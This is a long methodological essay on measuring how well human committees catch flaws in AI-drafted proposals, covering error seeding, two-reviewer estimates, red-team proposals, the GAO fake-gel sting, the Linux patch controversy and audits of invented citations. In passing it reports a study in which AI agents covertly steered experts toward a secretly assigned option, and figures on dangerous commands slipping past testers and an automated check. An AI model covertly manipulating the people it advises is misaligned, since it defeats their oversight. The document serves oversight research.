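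The estimate of 15 native flaws is very rough. Finding six flaws out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and dividing the nine native flaws found by those rates gives a total between 10 and 34. The true uncertainty is even larger because the count of nine also depends on chance.

A related rule shows how hard it is to prove that a document has no native flaws. If reviewers search until they have found all S planted flaws and find no native ones along the way, the confidence that there are none is S/(S + 1). A single native flaw, as hard to find as the others, would be missed only if it were the last of the S + 1 flaws to turn up, which has a 1 in S + 1 chance. For 95% confidence, the tester would have to plant 19 flaws. A committee paper with 19 deliberate errors is unlikely to pass for an ordinary one, so this approach suits a training exercise better than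 a live agenda.

Researchers have tested the assumptions behind error seeding in software. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 17 programs written by different people to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran before it failed. The planted errors were about as hard to find as the native ones, those already in the programs, which supports the method. But errors of the same type differed widely in how hard they were to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a native one. Something similar could happen in a budget if a tester raises a cost that the chatbot had set too low.

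The count of native flaws will also be too low if members stop reading once they find a fatal planted flaw, so the tester has to ask them to finish each paper even if they have already decided to reject it.

### Two reviewers and no planted flaws

Another method needs no planted flaws at all. Two people read the same document separately and list what they find. Let n1 be the number of flaws the first reader finds, n2 the number the second finds, and m the number on both lists. The second reader found m of the first reader's n1 flaws, so her catch rate is roughly m/n1. Dividing her total by that rate gives

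total flaws = n1·n2/m.

If the first reader finds ten flaws, the second finds eight and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 16. The two readers have found 13 different flaws, so about three remain to be found.

Biologists developed this estimate to count animals, and researchers at Bell Labs applied it to software reviews. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), their early work covered 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects, so they could not check their estimates. For small numbers, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 15.5 here. It also works when the two lists have nothing in common, whereas the simpler formula would divide by zero.

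The estimate is too low when both readers tend to notice the same flaws. For example, a policy might have 20 flaws, ten obvious and ten subtle, and each reader might have a 90% chance of finding any obvious flaw and a 10% chance of finding any subtle one. On average, each reader finds ten flaws and about eight are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 12. The two readers have together found nearly 12, so anyone relying on the estimate would think the search was almost complete, even though about eight flaws remain. If the readers instead divide the work, with one checking the law and the other the money, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

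Anthropic's experiment allows a rare test of the method because the number of dangerous commands was known. The testers can be treated as one reader and the automated check as the other. The testers stopped 143 commands, the check stopped 937 and both stopped 137, so the estimated total is 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or 978. The true total was 1,053. The estimate is only 7% too low, but the error is much larger for the number that got past both, which is what the method is meant to find. Together they stopped 943, so the estimate implies that 35 got through, when 110 did. The check stopped 96% of the commands that testers stopped, compared with 89% of all dangerous commands, and this small difference made the estimate miss about two-thirds of those that got through.

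*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compares several such formulas using data from real inspections of requirements documents. The formulas tended to underestimate the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

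El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, are more hopeful about pairs, because they ask only whether the estimate leads to the right decision about whether to inspect again. They simulated 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty, with 30 defects and 1,000 inspections in each, and Chapman's formula did best. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the organisation wants them to find at least 57%. An estimate 20% too low puts the total at 24 defects and the catch rate at 83% instead of 67%, but the document passes either way. If the inspectors had found only 15 defects, the same error would have raised the estimated catch rate from 50% to 63%, and the document would have passed when it needed a second inspection.

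A seven-member committee has enough people for the better formulas if at least four of them read the paper and write down the flaws they find before they talk to each other. Members who share a professional background or start from the same summary are likely to notice the same flaws, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### When the AI system's own flaws are harder to find

The limits and catch rates from planted flaws strictly apply only to flaws like the planted ones, which is the most serious threat to the method. People who plant errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define, according to research that Aurigemma and Panko review, and seeding has been better at estimating how many easy errors remain than how many hard ones.

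Aurigemma and Panko used real errors instead of planted ones. Their 44 spreadsheets contained 97 mistakes that business students had made while preparing a two-year income forecast. Other students, who did not know whether there were any errors, found 54 of them, or 56%. Aurigemma and Panko regard this as comparable to earlier laboratory studies, in which people found 50% to 80% of planted errors. But the comparison is loose, because the 44% of errors the students missed is slightly below the highest earlier miss rate, 50%, and more than twice the lowest, 20%.

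Error-checking software did far worse. In this study, two programs usefully flagged a native (unplanted) error in five of 970 opportunities, whereas some programs in an earlier study had caught 80% or more of the planted errors. The two studies tested different programs, however, and in a third study, of 50 working business spreadsheets, automated tools were credited with finding most of the errors detected. Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the inspectors in that third study, who spent about three hours on each spreadsheet and could not question its author, missed many errors that software can't detect.

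They attribute the poor result partly to the kind of mistake. Most of the students' errors were planning errors, in which the author had the wrong idea of what a cell should contain, rather than slips in carrying out the right idea. People found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the slips. A tester who changes a figure in an appendix plants something close to a slip. ChatGPT's mistake of allowing data centers in a district that Kingsland does not have was closer to a planning error. Still, in some programs, faults that people planted by hand have proved harder to find than real ones.

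Ghanem proposed the coincident-failure ratio for software. It divides reviewers' miss rate on the AI system's own flaws by their miss rate on planted ones. If the ratio is above 1, a score based on planted flaws overstates how well reviewers catch the system's own flaws.

The ratio comes from older work on why separately written programs fail together. For each proposal x, let b(x) be the chance that the AI system puts in a serious flaw of some type, and t(x) the chance that the committee misses that flaw if it is there. The average chance that a flaw both occurs and gets through is

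average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the proposals on which the AI system tends to err are also those on which the committee tends to miss flaws. Dividing the whole expression by the product of the two averages gives the ratio. In this invented example, half the proposals are routine and half are unusual:

| | AI system makes a flaw | Committee misses it | Both happen |
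|---|---|---|---|
| Routine proposals | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Unusual proposals | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 18% |

If the two rates were unrelated, a flaw would get through in 30% × 40%, or 12%, of proposals, but it gets through in 18%. The covariance is six percentage points and the ratio is 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5. A tester who plants flaws evenly across both kinds of proposal will measure a miss rate of 40%. But five out of six of the AI system's own flaws are in unusual proposals, and the committee misses 60% of the system's flaws.

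This kind of gap is fairly easy to narrow by planting more flaws where the AI system makes most of its own. It is harder to narrow when reviewers share a blind spot with the system. Ghanem expects people to share fewer blind spots with an AI system than another AI system would, but argues that reviewers lose some of that independence if they read the system's answer before forming a view. These are hypotheses, since the paper proposes the measure and a protocol for testing it but reports no new experiment. Nobody seems to have published a ratio for a real committee.

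In the error-seeding example, the committee missed 40% of the planted flaws. If the ratio is 1.5, it missed 60% of the native ones, so the nine it found are 40% of the total. The estimate then rises from 15 native flaws to 22 or 23, and the number still hidden rises from six to 13 or 14. At a ratio of 2, there would be 45 native flaws. The estimate is very sensitive to the ratio, which the tester can usually only guess.

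To measure the ratio, experts would find native flaws in a batch of AI drafts and leave them in place, while the tester planted a similar number in other drafts. Ghanem recommends reporting the ratio separately for each type of flaw and measuring it again whenever the model changes. Few boards could collect enough results for a precise estimate. If a committee misses 12 of 20 native flaws and eight of 20 planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.9. With 200 flaws of each kind and the same miss rates, the interval runs from 1.2 to 1.8. Even then, the ratio is probably too low, because it leaves out native flaws so subtle that the experts missed them too.

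### Claims that 4, 12, 30 and 200 tests can support

The figures below are for planted flaws. The miss rate for native flaws is the miss rate for planted flaws multiplied by the ratio, so at a ratio of 1.5 the upper limit after 12 tests without a miss rises from 22% to 33%.

| Tests | Highest likely miss rate after no misses | Likely catch rate if the committee catches half | A claim the tests can support | A claim they cannot support |
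|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 7% to 93% | After four misses, the committee catches no more than about half of such flaws | After no misses, the committee is careful |
| 12 | 22% | 21% to 79% | After no misses, it catches at least three-quarters of such flaws | After two misses, it is a 90% committee and not a 60% one |
| 30 | 10% | 31% to 69% | After no misses, it catches about 90% or more of such flaws | It catches 90% of such flaws and not 80% |
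| 200 | 1.5% | 43% to 57% | Its catch rate is within about seven points of its score | It catches the AI system's own flaws equally often |

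## Submitting whole proposals that ought to be rejected

A committee that finds a planted flaw can correct it and approve the rest of the proposal. A red-team proposal can't be fixed this way because the whole idea is bad, so it tests whether the committee can reject a complete and plausible case.

Suppose a city keeps a $4 million emergency reserve in government bonds that pay 4%. An AI-drafted proposal would move all of it into one property company's bonds, which pay 9%, earning an extra $200,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, the sources are real and the draft includes a warning that bond prices can fall. But the city may need the money within days of a flood, and could lose most of it if the company fails. A member who checks every figure will find nothing to correct, so the committee has to reject the idea itself.

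The committee might try to improve the proposal instead of rejecting it, perhaps by asking for a progress report after six months. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which changes would count as stopping it. Limiting the investment to a small share of the reserve might count, but asking for a progress report would not, because the city would face the same risk.

People may find it hard to reject an AI system's recommendation. In a 2026 Anthropic study cited by Pistillo and colleagues, each AI agent had a secret assignment to promote one option, and the experts working with it picked that option in 86% of cases.

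### Designing the proposal

The tester first has to choose how bad the proposal should be. This affects what each result would mean, as some invented approval rates illustrate. Suppose an observer thinks a committee is equally likely to be careful or lax:

| Test proposal | A careful committee approves | A lax committee approves | Chance it is lax if it approves | Chance it is lax if it rejects |
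|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwise | 40% | 80% | 67% | 25% |
| Outrageous | 2% | 30% | 94% | 42% |

Approving an outrageous proposal is strong evidence of carelessness, but rejecting one is only weak evidence of care, because most lax committees would reject it too. A tester who wants to reassure the public should therefore use proposals that a lax committee would probably approve. A tester who suspects that nobody is reading the proposals can start with an outrageous one.

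Researchers should decide how obvious the problem is separately from how serious it is. The investment in the reserve proposal would be equally reckless whether the property company was named in the opening summary or on page 30. Submitting both versions to comparable panels would help show whether members miss the danger or see it and approve anyway.

Each bad proposal also needs a sound counterpart that looks equally unusual, such as moving part of the reserve into a different mix of short-term government bonds. A committee that rejects both may dislike change in general, which would show up as a high false-rejection rate.

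As with planted flaws, outside experts should first agree that a careful board or committee would reject the proposal. Otherwise, people will argue afterwards about whether the proposal deserved rejection instead of how well the committee scrutinised it.

The fewer people who know about the test, the better, but somebody usually has to present the paper and answer questions. That person would have to mislead colleagues face to face, so the tester needs a willing volunteer. If the chair knows, she may steer the discussion without meaning to. It is safer to tell the clerk and one person outside the committee.

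The last choice is how to stop an approved test proposal from being carried out. If the proposal is to move a city's reserve, the treasurer could do so the morning after the vote. A proposal to sign a contract with a supplier that does not exist is safer, because only the tester could take the next step. As with planted flaws, the committee's clerk should also hold back any approved proposal that is on the sealed list of tests.

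### A surgical gel that did not exist

In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent a fictitious study to three institutional review boards, the US ethics boards that approve research on people. A House subcommittee had asked for the test. Kutz (2009) described the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

GAO's investigators, who had no medical expertise, invented a company with a mailbox for an address and a gel called Adhesiabloc. Their study plan called for pouring a litre of the gel into a woman's abdomen after surgery, supposedly to help her heal. The plan identified only one ingredient, which made up 2.5% of the gel. The gel matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The investigators falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the gel for sale and forged a medical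 licence for the doctor in charge.

The boards responded very differently:

| | Coast IRB | Second board | Third board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asked for | A consent form that a ten-year-old could read | Results of the animal tests the protocol mentioned | The diagram for recording incisions, and details of when and where the work would happen |
| View of the study | "Probably very safe" | "Awful" and "junk" | "Riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |
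| Outcome | Approved, 7–0 | Refused by staff before any board vote | Rejected unanimously |

GAO withdrew the protocol from the two boards that objected, because its investigators could not answer the boards' questions. Coast, a company in Colorado Springs, neither asked to see the animal results nor searched the FDA's online database, which had no record of the supposed clearance. The false claim of clearance got the investigators past the main safety question, because according to Coast's minutes it meant that "risk assessment is not required".

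*Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012), the record of the March 2009 House hearing, gives some idea of how seven people came to vote yes. The doctor with primary responsibility for the review told the others that the protocol looked fine. A reviewing doctor asked whether the FDA had cleared the product, but nobody followed up, and he wrote that a lack of clearance would not change his recommendation. The chair relied on that recommendation and voted yes without reading the full protocol. The unanimous vote was therefore much weaker evidence of scrutiny than seven separate reviews would have been.

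One member of Congress said the minutes covered the whole discussion in about a paragraph. Short minutes can understate what a board did, and Coast's had been incomplete before. In a warning letter sent before the test, FDA (2008) objected that the board's minutes lacked required information about an advertisement that the chair had in fact revised. Coast said it had since hired someone specifically to take minutes. Even if the minutes left out some of the later discussion of the gel, the board still approved it without knowing what most of the gel was made of.

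### Coast's earlier record and its defence

Citing figures Coast had given the subcommittee, a congressman at the hearing said the company had approved all 356 proposals it reviewed over five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, replied that the figures might cover only files the company had audited. He said Coast had approved more studies than that and that its audits had overturned some approvals.

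Even if the 356 figure was right, it could not show whether any of those proposals should have been rejected. Unlike the record, the fictitious study included a proposal that two other boards had examined and found unacceptable.

Dueber called the test illegal. He argued that only the executive branch could run an undercover operation, and only with probable cause to suspect a crime. He accused GAO of mail fraud, wire fraud and forging a medical licence, and reported the agency to federal and state law enforcement. He said the affair had cost Coast over $100,000 and would force it to lay off at least five people. He would have preferred a conference with the industry and its regulators.

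He also defended the decision itself. The day before the hearing, Coast obtained a report from toxicologists who saw no sound scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. A congressman asked how they could have assessed a product when the protocol did not identify 97.5% of it. GAO had not checked the other boards' medical objections, and its witness said he lacked the expertise to judge the risk. An expert review beforehand would have avoided this weakness in the design.

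But Coast's review could have been poor even if the gel had been harmless. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) lists several failures, including that the board had not determined whether the study minimised the risks to patients or whether the benefits justified them. The FDA also found that the consent form, the only document the board had asked GAO to improve, lacked basic elements.

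Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or let new patients join existing ones. The restrictions affected about 300 studies and 3,000 researchers. According to Koustas's *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (2009), several large customers then left, and Coast decided to close.

### How far the result applies to other bodies

GAO searched online for independent boards and picked three whose initial paperwork seemed less burdensome than others'. It also noticed that Coast offered a coupon for a free first review worth $1,300. The three were not a sample of all ethics boards, and even if GAO had picked them at random, one approval in three would be consistent with almost any approval rate. GAO's witness told the hearing that he could not say whether the failures were isolated cases or "the tip of the iceberg".

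People in the field disagreed about what the test showed. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* quotes the head of another independent board, who thought the two refusals showed that there was "one bad apple" and that the system was working. Marjorie Speers, who ran an organisation that accredits research programmes, thought some hospital and university boards could have made the same mistake. She said the protocol had no plan for monitoring patients' safety, and many boards were unsure what such a plan should contain. None of the three boards had her organisation's accreditation, so the test provides little evidence about boards that have it.

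Even the two boards that refused the study did not notice that the company was fake. None of the three questioned the forged licence, although it was dated 1990 and Virginia requires doctors to renew every two years. A board can protect patients from a dangerous study without realising that its author is lying, but these oversights suggest that the boards examined the science much more closely than the people behind it.

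Those two boards stopped the protocol by asking for documents that GAO's investigators did not know how to produce. That defence is probably weaker now, because a chatbot could write a convincing report of animal tests in minutes and keep answering questions long after a human impostor would have given up. A committee judging AI-generated proposals would do better to check with a source the proposer does not control, such as by searching an official database or phoning the hospital. GAO dealt with the boards only by email and fax, and Kutz acknowledged that a call or a site visit would have exposed the deception.

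GAO also tested the government's own checks by registering a fake ethics board, whose president was a dog called Trooper, with the Department of Health and Human Services. The names on the forms included April Phuls and Timothy Wittless, and one address was in Chetesville, Arizona. The department also approved the fake device company's formal promise to follow the research rules, although the law required it to consider whether the ethics board was adequate. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, and an official said they checked whether applicants had filled in the required information.

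The joke names made it easy to show that nobody was reading closely. But if an official had spotted them, GAO would have learned very little about whether the department could detect a careful fraud. Approval in one test also influenced another, since staff at one of the boards that refused the gel said the company's government-issued number had made it look credible. A tester should therefore keep approved tests out of public registers, where other people may rely on them.

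### Defective patches for Linux

GAO had the authority of Congress, but Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested the maintainers of Linux without their permission. Linux is an operating system that runs much of the internet. Programmers improve it by emailing proposed changes, called patches, to the maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. In August 2020 Wu and Lu used false names to send the maintainers a handful of patches. Each appeared to fix a small bug but was meant to introduce a security weakness.

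Wu and Lu wanted to know whether maintainers would notice the weakness in a patch. If a maintainer approved one, the researchers planned to point out the weakness at once and supply a correct version, so the defective one would never enter Linux. The university's ethics board decided the study was not research on human subjects, and the researchers argued that they were studying a process, not individuals. The maintainers, who had given their time to review the patches, disagreed.

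In April 2021 another member of the research group sent patches that maintainers considered worthless. He said they came from a new tool for finding bugs, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected they were a second experiment. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," Kroah-Hartman wrote, and banned contributions from the whole university. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

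Linux developers then rechecked 435 earlier patches from the university. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that the vast majority were sound and that 39 needed fixing. Even at 15 minutes a patch, the work would have taken more than 100 hours. The researchers had planned for the risk of a bad patch getting into Linux, but not for the loss of trust. Once maintainers knew that members of the group had lied to them, they had reason to doubt the group's honest work too.

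The advisory board also reported that developers had caught or ignored every defective patch in the experiment. Both outcomes kept the patches out, but ignoring a patch is weaker evidence of scrutiny than explaining what is wrong with it, because a maintainer who never answers the email may not have opened it. Similarly, a committee may never vote on a proposal because its agenda is full.

### AI-written papers at a workshop

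In 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference. It had first asked the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers, who agreed. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of Sakana's papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it before publication, as it had promised.

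Sakana hoped these papers would pass, so they were not red-team proposals, and the acceptance does not prove poor scrutiny. Sakana later found mistakes in the papers, including a wrong citation, and judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. Workshops accept a larger share of submissions than the conference does, and the reviewers may have been right to think one paper was good enough.

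The same arrangement would suit a red-team proposal with little change. The organisers knew enough to stop the test, the reviewers knew something unusual was possible, and everyone had agreed what would happen to a successful paper. However, knowing this may have made reviewers read every submission more suspiciously than usual. Sakana's test also put nobody at risk, whereas a city that approved a reckless investment could lose money before anyone spoke up.

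### Consent and a way to stop

A committee can consent to a test without knowing when it will happen. At the start of the year, members might agree to receive up to two red-team proposals and rule out certain subjects, such as layoffs or a colleague's conduct. The clerk would ask anyone who joined later for the same consent. The members themselves should consent, not only the organisation, because they are the people the tester will deceive.

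Before submitting the proposal, the tester seals a record of its full text, the reasons a careful body would refuse it, the experts' opinions and the changes that would count as stopping it. The clerk keeps one dated copy and someone outside the organisation keeps another, so that the tester cannot redefine failure after seeing the vote.

The record also protects the tester. GAO's witness told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that, after Coast complained about the fictitious company, an FDA investigator was ready to pursue the matter with federal prosecutors. The outside holder of the record could have cleared up such a misunderstanding with one phone call.

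A named person should be able to halt the test at any time without asking the tester. Good reasons to halt it include an employee starting to act on the proposal, a reporter asking about it, or a member becoming distressed. This person should attend the meeting or be reachable throughout it, and should tell the committee the truth the same day.

GAO left its test running for much longer. Coast gave final approval on 6 November 2008 and withdrew it on 6 March 2009, after discovering on its own that the company did not exist. At the hearing, a congressman asked whether any patients had received the gel. Dueber said that he knew of none, but that Coast would not have checked until its six-month review. GAO's witness then said that there were no patients and that nobody had ever mixed the gel. GAO had not told the board this during the four months that the approval stood.

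Organisations should not punish individuals for failing a test they agreed to. Members who fear for their seats will oppose the programme, look for the tests and perhaps reject sound proposals to be safe. The report on a test can give the committee's decision and its general reasons without naming who voted for the proposal. If a chair admits that she did not read the proposal, it is better to ask whether she had time than to punish her.

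Coast's case was different because GAO was investigating a company on behalf of Congress, and patients' safety depended on the company's work. Asking for consent might have defeated the purpose of the investigation. Even so, the consequences went far beyond the one study. The FDA called its restrictions precautionary and said it had no specific knowledge that any of Coast's other studies lacked adequate protection. Although a regulator may have to act on one alarming result, a committee trying to improve should treat it as a reason to test further.

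### Legal limits

The legal risk depends on the country and on what the tester does. A private organisation does not have GAO's mandate, so it should not forge licences, impersonate real people or falsely claim a government agency's approval. It can usually build a bad proposal from plans and figures it invents instead.

Company directors have a legal duty to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent after they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without seeing the key documents. A test that reveals such habits could help directors meet this duty. But Delaware law also lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, and an officer who secretly gives them a false report undermines that reliance.

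The board itself should authorise the tests by a recorded vote, with advice from its lawyers. The resolution can state that approval of a test proposal has no legal effect. Tests should also avoid anything that feeds into the company's accounts or statements to investors, because a director might use the false figures in a real decision before anyone corrects them. Directors who learn that they approved a reckless plan are obliged to act on the result, and will be in a worse position if they change nothing and a real one is approved.

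### Is the deception worth it?

The Linux case is the best argument against deception. Committee members cannot check every statement in a paper, so they depend on their staff to be honest. If members learn that some papers are planted as tests, they may suspect innocent colleagues. Staff may also resent having to prove that their work is real, and the damage could outlast any benefit from the test.

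The opposite argument is that people who know about a test show only how they behave when tested. Coast's conduct supports this. Its board approved the gel in the autumn without checking the company, the licence or the FDA clearance. After Congress wrote in February asking for documents about the study, a team at Coast took three or four hours to establish that all three were false. Coast could have found the deception all along but had not looked, so it might have scored perfectly on a test announced in advance.

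The comparison is imperfect because the letter pointed Coast to one study, whereas with a general announcement the board would only have known to expect a test at some point. So advance consent with secret dates probably keeps much of the realism, although nobody seems to have measured how much. It also addresses most of the objection about trust, since the members have agreed to be deceived within limits and can end the programme.

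If red-team proposals are frequent, members will soon learn to treat any terrible proposal as a test, and a few may approve it in the belief that the clerk will stop it. Suppose that two in every 100 genuine proposals deserve outright refusal. If the tester adds four red-team proposals to those 100, two-thirds of the terrible proposals the committee sees will be tests. If the tester adds only one, a third will be tests, and members will have good reason to take any terrible proposal seriously.

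## Checking what has already been approved

A retrospective audit examines proposals the committee has already decided on, so it does not require deceiving the committee, as planted flaws and red-team proposals do. The flaws it counts are the AI system's own mistakes, which avoids the question of whether a tester's errors were realistic. But old proposals come with no list of known flaws, so the result is only as good as the reviewers' judgement.

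### How to run an audit

The auditor lists every decision from a chosen period and draws a random sample. Picking only cases that led to complaints would turn up plenty of flaws but would not show how common they are. The sample should include rejected proposals as well as approved ones, so that reviewers cannot tell that a proposal was approved just because it is in the sample.

Next, the auditor rebuilds each file as it stood on the day of the vote, with the same version of the proposal, the same appendices and nothing written later. Two or three reviewers with the relevant knowledge then read it. They should have played no part in the original decision, and they should not know what the committee decided or what happened afterwards.

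The reviewers grade each flaw by what a careful committee would have done about it. Here are some invented flaws in a plan to lease a building for a clinic:

| Grade | A careful committee would have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Rejected the proposal | The lease forbids medical use |
| Serious | Sent it back for correction | The budget leaves out a lift that the clinic needs |
| Minor | Approved it anyway | The floor area is wrong by 2% |

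Only fatal and serious flaws count as missed. The reviewers also ask whether a member could have found each flaw at the time. A member could have found the ban on medical use if the lease was in the appendix or if they could have asked for it. If the landlord went bankrupt a year later without any earlier sign of trouble, members could not have foreseen it. The auditor should report such cases separately and not count them against the committee.

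Most errors look obvious once somebody has pointed them out, so reviewers' opinions about whether an error could have been found are weak evidence. As with planted flaws, it is better to count how many reviewers found the error without help.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was more predictable than it was. Suppose the clinic's file includes a note that the landlord submitted its accounts two months late. A reviewer who knows about the bankruptcy may see a warning that the committee ignored, while one who doesn't will probably read past it, as the committee did. Knowing the outcome can also make a committee's decision look better than it was, as when a reckless investment happens to make money.

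Blinding the reviewers removes the knowledge that causes the bias. This is hard when the local news covered a decision, so the reviewers should come from another city or organisation, and the auditor should ask them afterwards which proposals they recognised.

The auditor can also measure hindsight bias by having the reviewers grade the proposals, then showing them the outcomes and asking them to grade again. If they call nine proposals seriously flawed the first time and 14 the second, hindsight probably explains much of the increase, although a bad outcome sometimes exposes a mistake that everyone had missed.

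### From the sample to an estimate

Suppose a committee decided on 250 AI-generated proposals in two years, and the auditor samples 85 of them. The figures count only proposals with a serious or fatal flaw that was findable at the time:

| | Decisions | Sampled | Flawed in the sample | Estimated flawed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 60 | 9 (15%) | 30 |
| Stopped | 50 | 25 | 15 (60%) | 30 |
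| All | 250 | 85 | 24 | 60 |

About 15% of the approvals were flawed. The committee received about 60 flawed proposals and stopped 30, a stop rate of 50%. It also stopped about 20 of the 190 sound ones, a false-rejection rate of 11%. Overall, about 60 of the 250 proposals (24%) were flawed. Dividing the 24 flawed proposals in the audit sample by the 85 sampled would give 28%, which is too high because the auditor sampled half of the stopped proposals but less than a third of the approved ones.

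An audit of approvals alone would have given the 15% flaw rate but not the stop rate, which is the share of flawed proposals that the committee stopped. The stop rate could have been anywhere from 0% (none of 30), if all 50 stopped proposals were sound, to 63% (50 of 80), if all 50 were flawed. An auditor can also use the flaw rate to calculate the upper limit on the stop rate from approval records, but an auditor who has sampled both approved and stopped proposals can estimate the stop rate directly.

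The estimate is still rough. With nine flawed proposals in a sample of 60, the 95% interval for the share of flawed approvals is about 7% to 27%, or 14 to 53 flawed approvals. The stop rate could therefore be from 36% to 68%, even if the figure for stopped proposals were exact.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Let s be the share of flawed proposals they recognise as flawed, and g the share of sound proposals they wrongly call flawed. If they call a share x of the approved proposals flawed, the true share is

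(x − g)/(s − g).

If the reviewers recognise 70% of flawed proposals and raise no false alarms, the 15% becomes 21%. If they also wrongly judge 5% of sound proposals to be flawed, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, giving 15.4%. The auditor can estimate the recognition rate, s, by planting flaws in some of the reviewers' files, as in error seeding. That estimate may be too high, because any flaw in an approved proposal has already been missed in one review and is probably harder to find than average.

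### When two panels disagree

If the reviewers would have rejected a proposal that the committee approved, the committee may have been careless, or the two groups may judge proposals differently. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how often committees of the same kind disagree.

In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS machine learning conference sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment without telling reviewers that another committee had the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues,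 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. The 23% figure treats 118 papers withdrawn after the first reviews as agreements, and excluding them raises it to 27%.

In 2021, the second committee rejected about 51% of the papers that the first had accepted. An audit panel that would have refused half of a committee's approvals might therefore be no more careful than the committee. However, each committee rejected 85% of the papers that the other had not accepted. The gap between these two rejection rates, which works like Youden's index, shows that both committees were responding to something in the papers. An auditor needs rejected proposals to calculate this gap, which is another reason to sample them.

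Beygelzimer and colleagues then asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had disagreed. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. In some cases, one committee had found a significant problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. Unlike splits over borderline papers, those cases are evidence of missed flaws. The committees were inconsistent even in spotting a particular kind of concern. One set flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

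NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions and judges them partly on novelty, so its committees probably disagree more than two city councils would about whether a budget adds up. An auditor can measure how much reviewers disagree by giving the same sample to two panels. Suppose one panel finds serious flaws in nine of the 60 approved proposals and the other in eight, with five in common. The auditor would report that 8% of the approvals were found seriously flawed by both panels and 20% by at least one. The panels should also name specific flaws that others can check, not just state how they would have voted.

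Agreement is also limited as evidence because, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree with each other and still choose badly. An auditor also can't always wait for later events to show whether a decision was right. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their citation counts. Scores did predict citations among rejected papers, so the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work.

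### Invented citations as a marker

Reviewers are much less likely to disagree about whether a cited study exists. Chatbots sometimes invent references, often with a real journal and a plausible title. Anyone can usually check a reference in a few minutes by searching for the title and opening the link. An invented reference is also a serious fault. The Association for Computational Linguistics argues that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the entire document, in a statement on rejecting papers with such citations before review (ACL).

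Invented citations are common enough to be useful to an auditor. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) analysed all the papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found at least one invented citation in nearly 300 of them, mostly from 2025. But suspicious references need checking by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented, in 14 papers, though it used a conservative standard and may have missed some. At one conference, the confirmed number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

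The best-known case is NeurIPS 2025, where GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 invented citations in 53 papers, though it also gives the number of papers as 51. The software flagged references it could not match online, and a member of GPTZero's machine learning team checked each one by hand (Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Three to five reviewers had read each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Two of the citations gave the first author as "Firstname Lastname". Thirteen of the 100 came from one paper, so an auditor should count flawed papers rather than flawed citations.

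The NeurIPS board replied that more work was needed to determine the implications. Even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, it said, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given a chatbot a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. Something like this happened with one listed paper, whose authors told GPTZero that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference and supplied the real one.

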